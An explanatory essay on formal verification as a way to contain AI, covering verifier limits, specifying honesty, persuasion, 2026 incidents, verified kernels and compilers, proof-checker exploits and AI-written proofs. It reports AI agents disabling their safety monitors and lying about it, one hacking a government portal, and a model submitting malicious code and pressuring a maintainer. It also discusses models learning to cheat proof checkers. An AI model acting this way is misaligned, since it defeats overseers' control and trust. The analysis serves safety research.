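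Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108. So these tools work well on the problems researchers set, and AI is making new tools quicker to build.

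But the networks in those problems are far smaller than a chatbot. The largest in the competition had 138 million parameters, the numbers set during training, and some of the problems for that network let only one pixel of an image vary. One benchmark covered transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, using two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters that were right only about 60 per cent of the time. The verifier had to prove that changing each colour value in a picture by at most 1/255 of the full scale wouldn't change the label. A model with a trillion parameters would be more than 7,000 times as large as the biggest network in the competition and about 13 million times as large as either of those transformers.

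The network size at which verification stops working depends on how much the input may vary. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit at roughly 10 million parameters, beyond which tools run out of time or produce bounds that are much too wide. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) mentions a method that became intractable on networks the size of BERT, a language model from 2018.

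It is easy to describe all the pictures that differ slightly from a given one, but much harder to describe all the ways of asking a question. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) could receive about 10^47 different texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that checking every text up to a given length is infeasible unless the inputs have some formal structure, such as a grammar. Even for a limited set of inputs, *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) finds that errors build up across a language model's attention layers until the bounds are too loose to be informative.

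This is mainly a problem of scale, and it may shrink. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some of the main methods work only on small networks so far, but predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, have already proved bounds for single layers of small language models, though verifiers can't yet propagate the bounds through a whole model.

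They also found a problem that better verifiers can't solve. When they replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2, an early language model, changed its prediction of the next word 21 per cent of the time, and in those cases there is no unchanged prediction for a verifier to prove.

### A specification for honesty

Even if a verifier could handle a network of any size, a company that wanted to prove its model never deceives anyone would still have to define deception in terms of the network's numbers.

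A formal specification meant to rule out deception could require that the model never produce a false sentence. This would forbid fiction and honest mistakes, and somebody would have to supply a list of every truth. It would also allow some deception. For example, if the owner of a water tank asks the AI running it whether the valve is working, the AI could truthfully reply that the valve passed its last inspection but leave out that the valve jammed that morning.

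A better attempt would be "the model never tries to make somebody believe what it takes to be false", which is closer to what people mean by deception. But somebody would have to work out which of the model's internal numbers amount to believing that the valve is jammed and which amount to trying to hide it, and be right in every situation the proof covers. Interpretability researchers look for structures of this kind, and any mistake they made would carry over into the specification.

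Ladner and Althoff show how such a mistake could happen. Researchers often interpret a layer of a language model by training a simpler network to replace it, with features that people can label. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, a request activates features about cultivating a pathogen, so a safety auditor would block it. After a slight rewording, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

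Ladner and Althoff then proved an upper limit on how far the stand-in could differ from the real layer. Retraining the stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 reduced this limit by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to survive rewording, perhaps because GPT-2 is so sensitive to it. This is a good use of formal methods, because it shows how far people can trust an interpretation. But if a company proved that a feature labelled "deception" always stayed low, it would still need separate evidence that the label was correct.

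Narrower kinds of honesty are easier to specify. European law requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when somebody asks, and one benchmark in the verification competition tests whether a network can recognize that question. A language model turns the user's sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies them. Researchers generate many rewordings of a question, treat each one's 30 numbers as a point, and draw a box around the points. The verifier tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, so a new wording could land outside the box. It also doesn't show that the chatbot answers truthfully after the network recognizes the question.

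Ammann's reply to all this is that GSAI is meant to contain large models, not to verify them. This is a good answer to the objection that GSAI depends on solving the problem of honesty.

The gate still leaves a misaligned model misaligned, so it has to cover everything the model could use to cause harm. But developers want models for plenty of work that has no formal specification, such as giving advice or helping to design the next model. Alignment training and interpretability can start on such work without a complete definition of honesty, though that doesn't mean they will work well. Nobody has proved that such a definition is impossible, but finding one is a conceptual problem that a faster verifier wouldn't solve.

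### People in the world model

The proof about the water tank easily covered any way people might draw off water, because opening a tap can only lower the level. But an AI that can send those people messages may also persuade them, so an engineer who wants to prove that the messages do no harm needs a model of what people might do after reading them.

Under the most cautious model, a reader might do anything a person can do. No message would then meet the specification, because somebody could commit a terrible crime after reading "good morning", though they might also have done so without reading it. The specification therefore has to limit how much a message increases the chance of serious harm, for example to one in a million. Proving this requires a limit on how strongly words can influence a mind, and psychology has not established one.

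One commenter asked Ammann how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann had already set aside problems that depend on particular individuals, unless individual differences average out across a large group. But persuasion can undermine that exception too.

Suppose a town has 100,000 households, and at any moment each has a 5 per cent chance of running a tap at 10 litres a minute. Average demand is 50,000 litres a minute, and if the households act independently, it will almost never exceed 55,000. An engineer might assume that limit in a proof about the reservoir. Then an AI spreads a false rumour that the water is about to be cut off. If 20 per cent of households start filling their baths, demand rises to 200,000 litres a minute and the proof no longer applies. The engineer could instead assume that every tap is open at once, but would then have to build for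 a million litres a minute, 20 times the average.

A gate can prevent persuasion by narrowing what the AI may say. An AI that can only pick one of four pump settings has little opportunity to persuade anyone. This restriction is reasonable for a pump controller, but it would make a chatbot useless.

The people who write specifications can also be misled. Advocates hope that AI will help them build world models, but a misaligned assistant could argue that inflow never exceeds 4 litres a second when it can reach 5. If the engineers believed it, the gate would approve unsafe plans with valid proofs. They could ask people who haven't spoken to the assistant to check each assumption against measurements, although this would take some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

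Better psychology might eventually provide some of the missing limits, but somebody would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. A doctor persuading a frightened patient to have a vaccine may use much the same techniques as a fraudster persuading that patient to hand over their savings.

### Harm within the rules

A gatekeeper stops actions that break the specification, so an AI can still do harm in ways the specification allows. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay approved suppliers up to £10,000 per payment, and an engineer proves that the agent can't pay anyone else or exceed the limit. The agent could still pay the same £9,000 invoice 30 times without breaking a rule. The company would lose £261,000 unless the supplier returned the extra payments.

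The company could forbid duplicate payments and set a daily limit of £50,000. This would reduce the loss from the next mistake, but on a busy day some suppliers would have to wait for their money. Each stricter rule takes away some of the freedom that made the agent useful. Sometimes the best solution is to give the agent fewer permissions. If it can only prepare payments for a person to approve, it will be slower, but it can't pay anyone 30 times by itself.

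It can also be hard to tell from an action alone whether it is harmful. For example, emailing a document to a journalist may be a leak or an authorised press release. A specification can require approval from a particular person, but whether the proof prevents harm then depends on that person's judgement.

Actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose two farms draw water from a river that carries 100 litres a second, and each has a controller proven never to take more than its licensed 60. Both proofs are valid, but the river runs dry if both farms take their full allowance. Trying to prove that the river never runs dry would expose the problem, but only if somebody modelled both farms together. This problem may be common when many companies use AI agents, since nobody is responsible for modelling all of them together.

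### Systems outside the gate

Even a perfect specification helps only where people use it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without a gatekeeper, and a proof about the developer's own data centre does not cover these copies. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes a related problem for people who do want the safe version. A malicious compiler can insert a hidden fault into a network already proved clean when it translates the network into the form that a chip runs.

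Competition gives companies a reason to skip the gatekeeper. Suppose two companies sell similar agents, and a gatekeeper would delay each release by three months. If both install one, neither gains an advantage, but if only one does, its rival gets three months of extra sales. Each company therefore does better without a gatekeeper, whatever the other does, unless customers or the law give it a reason to install one. Every expensive safety measure has this problem, but it may be worse for gatekeepers because they also block some work that customers would pay for.

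A government could require gatekeepers by law, and then no company would lose out to a domestic rival. Getting other countries to do the same is much harder, and ARIA's programme no longer counts on it. Locks on servers and DNA machines don't depend on AI developers, but all the owners of those machines have to install the locks.

Proofs also do little about the danger that AI could let a small group take power, because a gatekeeper enforces whatever its owner specifies. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally could order a security system that obeys only commands signed with the president's key. Engineers might be able to prove that it does exactly this, which would make it harder for the president's opponents to break into. They could also prove that a system acts only when three of five independent bodies have signed the command. The mathematics is much the same in both cases,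 so the choice between them is political. If a country has already decided to divide power like this, a proof could make the decision harder to evade.

### Three incidents from 2026

We can test these limits against three real incidents. A narrow property would have helped most in the most recent one. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), on 3 October an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Its instructions had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off.

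An access-control property requiring that no action by the agent can change the alerts or their settings could have prevented the first of these cases. In the second case the agent was building new software, so the computer that runs the software would also have to refuse to start any program without a monitor. Engineers can state both properties precisely. OpenAI hasn't determined whether its agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring, but the properties would hold either way.

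Neither property would have stopped the agent from lying about what it had done. A log that the agent couldn't edit would have made this lie easy to catch, but no log can cover everything people need to ask an agent about. A proof that the monitor is running also doesn't show that it detects bad behaviour.

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it reached both public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

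The natural property to prove here is that the portal never gives a non-public file to anyone without permission. Proving this would have stopped the agent if it had exploited a flaw in the portal's software, but not if an administrator had set the permissions wrongly, because the proof takes the permissions as given. OpenAI could have restricted the agent to approved websites, but somebody would probably have approved a portal full of public health statistics for health research. To stop the agent, OpenAI would have needed to restrict it to a list of specific files. So the most useful proof was one for the Australian government to commission, and it would not have protected the many other portals the same agent could have entered.

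The third incident happened during a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how a model from Anthropic submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

A proof of isolation would have prevented all of this if the institute had wanted isolation, but it ran the test with internet access switched on. It could have used a gate that let the model read web pages but not create accounts or submit anything. Engineers could define most of this restriction precisely, though they would have to watch for websites where opening a link changes something. Without such a gate, they would have needed to specify what makes code malicious and what makes a message to a maintainer manipulative. But the gate would have made the test less realistic, since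 a model that can't submit code can't show whether it would submit malicious code to a stranger. A realistic copy of the project on a sealed network might have been the best compromise.

In all three cases, a restriction could have helped even without a proof. OpenAI could have denied its agents access to the monitoring settings, and the institute could have unplugged a cable. A proof is worth the extra effort when an ordinary restriction might contain a flaw that the agent can find, which is a real concern now that models can discover unknown flaws in software. But a week spent setting up a missing restriction will probably prevent more harm than a week spent proving that an existing one is perfect.

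## How guarantees have held up in real systems

Proving a restriction is worth the extra effort only if proved restrictions hold up better than unproved ones once people use and attack them. Most of the evidence comes from conventional software, because engineers were proving properties of kernels and compilers well before anyone proposed a gatekeeper for an AI.

### A kernel and two aircraft

An operating-system kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undo the protections of every program running on it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the 8,700 lines of C in their kernel do exactly what a mathematical specification describes. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request. The proof assumes nothing about how other programs behave, so it covers malicious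 programs as well as buggy ones.

Before the last stage of the proof began, students using the kernel and engineers adapting it to a second type of processor had found 16 defects. The proof then found another 144, though it took several times as much work as writing the kernel. Student projects are a fairly gentle test, so these figures don't show that a proof works better than a serious testing campaign. But they leave out an earlier stage of the proof, which had led to about 500 changes in the kernel's specifications, roughly half of them because of bugs.

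The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. The developers have since removed that assumption on some processors by checking the machine code against the C code. Customers can easily overlook another assumption, which concerns devices that write straight into memory without going through the processor. According to seL4's list of assumptions, a faulty driver for one of these devices could overwrite the kernel, so anyone who adds such a device has to verify its driver too.

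DARPA, the American defence research agency, put the kernel into aircraft in its HACMS programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional hackers attacked a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a two-seat helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The researchers rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases, and the hackers attacked again after each one.

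| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work began | Six weeks, with all source code and documents | They took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | The same | They could not break in by radio |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | The same, plus administrator control of one section of an onboard computer | They could not get out of that section or disturb the aircraft's operation |
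| Phase 3, helicopter | Malicious software planted by a mechanic or hidden in a camera | It could not make the helicopter leave its permitted area |

In one phase 2 test, the hackers attacked the quadcopter from inside while it was flying. They destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. In August 2021 DARPA invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking conference to try to hack the quadcopter. Richards, who managed the programme, told Air Force Magazine that nobody succeeded.

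It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and one of the improvements was to make it ignore messages from unknown senders. An ordinary engineer could have added that without proving anything, and the programme had no version with ordinary fixes but no proofs for comparison. The phase 2 test is better evidence, because the attackers started inside the computer and seL4's proven isolation separated them from the verified software.

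The hackers also weren't allowed to touch the aircraft or attack the hardware, limits that an enemy would not respect. The researchers had proved that once the quadcopter received a genuine, well-formed command, the command would eventually reach the motors, but a radio jammer could stop the quadcopter from receiving it.

### The same test for every compiler

Compilers are a fairer comparison. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and a bug in the compiler can make a correct program fail. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If a program prints 0 when compiled with two of them and 1 when compiled with a third, the third compiler is probably wrong. They found, for example, that one version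 of GCC, a widely used free compiler, could treat 1 as greater than 255.

Over three years they reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in its main free rival, LLVM. One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. Six CompCert bugs silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, the part that reads the programmer's code, which the proof didn't cover. Two more came from a mistake in CompCert's formal description of a processor, and a later tool in the build process caught the resulting bad instructions.

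Yang and colleagues attributed 49 bugs to the middle of the GCC compiler, the part that rearranges a program to make it run faster, and 75 to the same part of LLVM. They found none in the same part of CompCert, which had been proved correct. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, about six processor-years of testing had not made the newest version produce wrong code.

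This is probably the best evidence that a narrow guarantee is worth having, because the same tests covered the proved and unproved parts of one program, and only the unproved parts produced wrong code. CompCert's advantage over GCC may come partly from attempting fewer optimizations, which gives it fewer chances to get one wrong. Fisher and colleagues report that the code it produced ran about 12 per cent slower than GCC's at a common setting. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 49 and zero.

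### Bugs at the edge of the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it even when messages arrive late or a machine fails. The rules for reaching agreement are notoriously easy to get wrong. The researchers read the code, fed the systems damaged and duplicated messages, and checked for bugs already known from unverified systems.

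*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* found 16 bugs in three such systems. In more than eight months of work, it found none in the verified rules for reaching agreement, whereas mature unverified systems had many bugs of that kind. Eleven of the 16 were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and nine of those 11 made servers crash or hang. For instance, a server running Verdi, one of the three systems, crashed when only part of a client's request had arrived, because the code was written as if requests always arrived whole.

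Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or repeat them. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a question after the question had disappeared.

Two bugs were in specifications. If a customer asks a bank to pay £50 and the network delivers the request twice, the bank should pay only once. IronFleet's server handled repeated requests correctly, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers changed seven lines to switch the safeguard off, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't regard this as a bug because, they said, they had never understood the specification to promise it. But a bank that relied on the word "verified" could easily have assumed that repeated requests were covered.

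The other three bugs were in the verification tools. When the program that searches for proofs crashed, one of IronFleet's tools reported that everything had passed. The package also contained mismatched files that caused this crash, so the two faults together could make any code appear verified.

A newer case is lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library with a proof of correctness in Lean. A tester found two bugs but no error in the proved code. One bug let an attacker tie up the program, because no specification ruled this out. The other was a memory error in the software that runs compiled Lean programs. The table counts bugs by cause, except for a few CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues don't trace to a cause.

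| Where the fault was | CompCert | IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification or model | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unproved code around the proof | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| The proof tools | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The proved code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are unsurprising, because if the proof is valid, the proved code can't depart from its specification and any fault must be somewhere else. The important questions are how many faults remain in the other rows and how many the last row would have contained without a proof. The bugs in ordinary compilers and databases suggest that the last row would have contained many.

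The other rows also suggest what to do after finishing a proof. Fonseca and colleagues note that the faulty connecting parts were typically only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the guarantee depended on. Their tests for just these parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs. If a team has proved its core but hasn't tested the connecting parts, a month of testing them is probably more useful than a month of proving something else about the core.

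### When the memory changes by itself

Hardware can also break a guarantee, and none of these investigations covered that. The best-known example is Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip until bits flip in the next row.

Suppose one of those bits records whether a user may change a file, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. A proof of access control shows that no instruction changes this bit without permission. In a Rowhammer attack, no instruction changes it. The attacker only reads memory that the rules allow anyone to read, and the physics of the chip causes the neighboring permission bit to change. The proof's model of the hardware assumes that reading leaves memory unchanged, so it is an unsound model of that chip.

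seL4's developers make the general point that their proof doesn't apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory. But cosmic rays strike at random, and Rowhammer lets an attacker aim.

In a comment on his piece with Goldhaber, Omohundro calls the existing fixes "fairly hacky" and notes that attackers have found ways round them and that memory becomes more vulnerable as it gets denser. He would like a formal model of the chip's electrical and material behaviour, which a tool could use to translate any program into an equivalent one that provably never reads memory in a dangerous pattern. This would replace an assumption about physics with a provable property of software, but the model would have to be correct for every new chip design.

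### Proof checkers under attack

A gatekeeper relies on its proof checker for every decision, so a flawed checker is worse than a flawed proof. A checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. If it accepts even one contradiction, anyone can use that to derive any claim, including "this schedule is safe". An AI may therefore get a checker to accept a false proof, even though Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI can prove a false theorem.

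In the summer of 2026, people found several flaws of this kind in Lean, some with the help of AI. The 22 July release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. An attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as Lean's kernel, the small core that does the final checking. An attacker who could do that could already cheat in cruder ways. The flaw did not affect comparator, the tool that isolates the checker from a proof's author.

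On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Lean accepted the disproof, and so did Nanoda, an independently written checker. Kumar, whose company uses a rival checker with its own proof of correctness, had found a bug in Lean and combined it with an unrelated bug in Nanoda.

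People who read the file could see that it was cheating. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small example and reported the bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to the extracts in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Nanoda bug had also been reported and fixed very recently, so users who had just updated Nanoda would have been safe. Lean's notice recommends keeping both programs up to date and promises more testing and more independent checkers.

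*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a very short "proof" that the security company produced in September. Lean has an option that accepts the result of running compiled code as a step in a proof, and the compiled version of one text-handling function didn't match its mathematical definition. This time the kernel worked correctly, and the flaw was in the unproved code around the proof. Such a flaw is easy to catch because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, and the list for this one had an extra entry for the compiler. The developers merged a fix for a memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

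A second checker protects very well against accidents, as long as its errors are unrelated to the first one's. It is much weaker against an adversary who knows a flaw in each checker and writes a proof that exploits both flaws, as Kumar did, though a third checker would still have made his job harder.

### A bet of $256

Two specialists have bet on how bad this could get. One works on formal methods and computer security, and the other writes and reviews code that extends Lean. The security researcher wins if all of the following happen within a year of their announcement:

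- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result, and it passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- The proof is wrong, because of a subtle mistake in its statement or a flaw in Lean.
- Nobody discovers this for at least 48 hours.

The security researcher argues that AI companies can train a model by rewarding it whenever a proof checker such as Lean accepts its proof, and that models trained on rewards regularly learn to cheat. A model that finds a flaw in Lean during training gets the reward without doing the mathematics. If it also has to get past other AI systems that look for cheating, training may make it good at fooling people too. The researcher also cites Rowhammer as a reason to be humble about what a clever attacker might find.

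The Lean programmer mostly agrees and expects more flaws and more cheating, but thinks experts would catch a false proof quickly. Code that tampers with Lean has to use unusual functions, which are easy to search for. Comparator also passes along the finished proof as plain data that can't run anything, so investigators can safely examine it in as many ways as they like. For instance, when somebody rewrote the faulty definition in the Collatz file as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejected it.

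The Lean programmer worries most about how long proofs can be. Anthropic's genuine computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take about five months. A small trick in a file that long might well go unnoticed for 48 hours unless an automatic search found it.

Even if the Lean programmer wins the bet, a gatekeeper may not be safe. Mathematicians can wait two days before believing a theorem, but a gate on a power grid may have to accept or reject a command within a second, before any expert has seen the proof. Its designers could accept only short proofs in a much simpler language than Lean's, with fewer places where a flaw could go unnoticed. They could also use a checker that is itself proved correct. Lean's community is working on one, but at the time of the bet it hadn't yet covered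 the complicated feature behind the Collatz bug.

### A lock that nobody can pick

All these examples concern software. Proving something useful about a physical object that people attack by hand requires modeling metal, friction and the attacker's tools. Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a small test of whether this is possible, which is to design a mechanical lock and prove that nobody can pick it. In 2024 Hatfield-Dodds called the idea "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. He offered a similar bet against anyone proving useful bounds for all the popular machine-learning methods.

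Omohundro declined to bet, explaining that he was saying such projects should happen, and wasn't predicting that they would. But another supporter of the approach took up the lock bet, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed these terms in the comments under Goldhaber and Omohundro:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design, with a proof that nobody can pick the lock mechanically, and at least three working copies.
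- If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, with the design available to them in advance. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed, and the supporter wins if they make credible attempts and fail.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that are secure in this way.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it isn't clear whether anyone made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity.

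At these odds, the supporter breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9 per cent. The supporter had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months but saw none, and later put the chance of winning below 10 per cent. The supporter did not concede. In early December 2026, the first deadline was less than four weeks away.

Part of the difficulty is defining what counts as picking a lock. One commenter asked about an electronic key that senses the lock and adjusts its shape. Omohundro suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that decides whether it is right, so that nothing a picker can reach reveals anything about the correct key. This would defeat a large class of tools, including some that nobody has invented. A proof that the lock can't be picked would still assume that the factory made the parts accurately enough, which is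 one reason to ask for three copies and let people attack them.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet because nobody built the lock, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible and stronger evidence about how much work has gone into physical guarantees. A mechanical lock is far simpler than a power grid or a DNA synthesizer, so a funder who wants proofs about those machines could learn a good deal by paying somebody to build the lock first.

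## What AI provers change about the cost

Guarantees like seL4's have held up well, but for many years very few projects had the resources to produce one. seL4's developers spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing their kernel and about 20 proving it correct. About nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The proof was 200,000 lines long for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

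In 2009, seL4's developers expected a second kernel to take about 8 person-years for code and proof, twice what a standard cost model predicted for an ordinary kernel of the same size. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) put the cost of seL4 at two to three times that of low-assurance software, mainly because verification took so much human labour. Paying double may be reasonable for helicopter software, but few companies would do it for software they can patch quickly.

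Changes also took a lot of work. When the developers added interrupts and some other large features, they spent several person-months on the design and code and another 1.5 to 2 person-years updating the proof.

### Large theorems in a few weeks

Mathematicians who wanted computer-checked proofs had the same trouble. Formalizing a proof means spelling out every step that a human reader would fill in. Fifteen people spent six years doing this for the Feit–Thompson theorem, according to Han (韩, 2026) in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* ("AI writes nearly a million lines of code to check an enormous mathematical proof"). The theorem is one step in the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof of the classification fills about 15,000 pages.

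Between January and August 2026, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University used AI to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem and three later theorems that build on it. In October the company Axiom Math finished formalizing the whole classification of finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, but they also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more serious.

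Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's technical report, people occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to do the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

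In both cases the agents were formalizing results that mathematicians already accepted. But nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, until Levent Alpöge released an AI-driven proof on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. One independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

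In 2024, Dickson expected AI to be a major help in using formal verification against serious AI threats only once it was superintelligent, if ever, while Omohundro expected that help in about two years. Omohundro's estimate was about right for proving theorems. But Dickson's doubts were mainly about models and specifications, which these theorems hardly test.

Fermat's theorem hasn't changed since he wrote it down in the 1630s, and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had checked it carefully. For a program, someone usually has to write the specification first, then revise it when the customer's requirements change.

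### Programs that come with proofs

Most benchmarks for verified code avoid this difficulty by supplying the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications and asked AI models for programs with proofs. The success rates Tegmark quoted, from 27 per cent in Lean to 82 per cent in Dafny, come from this work.

In an easier test, the model gets a Dafny program without the hints that the verifier needs, and has to put them back. Bursuc and colleagues report that success on this test rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. For the 96 per cent figure, a program counts as solved if any of the models solved it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives about 89 per cent for the best single model. Pooling the models is reasonable here because a user can run them all and keep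 whichever proof the verifier accepts. For most tasks it would be misleading, because the user wouldn't know which model's answer to believe.

By 2026, researchers were using AI to verify whole components. The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a 6,657-line Unix-like kernel for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how two MIT researchers verified xv6 with Claude agents in 102 days, including the time to build their framework. For two people, that is at most 204 days of work, or less than one person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 during the work. Their proof covers the exact bytes that the processor runs, so unlike seL4's original proof, it doesn't assume that the compiler is correct.

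Some of the saving comes from better starting materials, including an official formal description of the processor. The xv6 proof also leaves out some things that seL4's proofs cover. It shows that the kernel never does certain wrong things, but not that it will eventually respond to a request or that one program's secrets can't leak to another.

The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 per line of code, which is roughly ten times seL4's ratio. Ten times as much proof used to take roughly ten times as much work, but proof length matters much less when agents write the proof and a checker verifies it. Longer proofs still take longer to check, and the complete xv6 build takes 81 minutes.

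Proofs also take less work to maintain now. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6, and a typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took about 12 hours, partly because the specification had changed. Most of these updates were far smaller than adding interrupts to seL4, but most software updates are small, and even these would have been tedious to prove again by hand.

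Other projects report similar results. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a just-in-time compiler, which turns a program into machine code as the program runs. One researcher guided the agents that wrote it, and the first version with a proof took about ten working days. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents working in parallel moved a verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks, though they had an existing proof to follow.

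In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to write and verify a collection of security software, including FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Supervising the agents on FrodoKEM took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for something comparable. After counting the time spent on reviews and on instructions for the agents, Philipp estimates from this single comparison that supervision took 20 to 40 times less human time than doing the work by hand. For most of the collection, including FrodoKEM, the proof shows only that the program never crashes or reads outside its memory, not that it computes the right answer.

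### What people still have to do

The xv6 project cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus some rented computers. The agents processed 174 billion input tokens, so paying by the token would probably have cost much more. If each of the two researchers' time is worth $150,000 a year, their 102 days cost about $84,000, far more than the subscriptions.

They spent much of that time deciding how to describe the kernel. For example, the agents first described every file operation in terms of individual disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. They could finish only after the researchers made them introduce the ideas of a file and a directory. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers discarded the work and started again with a more precise request.

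Once somebody has supplied a specification, producing a proof can take little extra computation. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested agents on real issues from software projects. Requiring a proof changed their token use by less than 6 per cent when they already had a specification and a verifier.

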